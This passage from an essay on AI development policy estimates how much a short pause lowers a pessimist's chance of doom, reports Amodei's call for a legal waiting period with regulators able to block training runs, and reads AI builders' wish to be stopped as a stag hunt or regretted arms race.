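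Even a short delay has some value to a pessimist. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, six weeks would lower a 99 per cent chance of doom to 97.8 per cent, more than doubling the chance of survival. But by the same calculation, it would be best to keep waiting for about 16 years, which no company has offered to do.

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. Diario TI reports that he wants a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and regulators who can block training runs, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Ruxandra Teslo, describes people who create AI as feeling helpless, and says some would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Someone who saw the contest as a suicide race could simply stop, so wanting to be stopped along with everyone else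 makes more sense in a stag hunt or in an arms race that the players regret.
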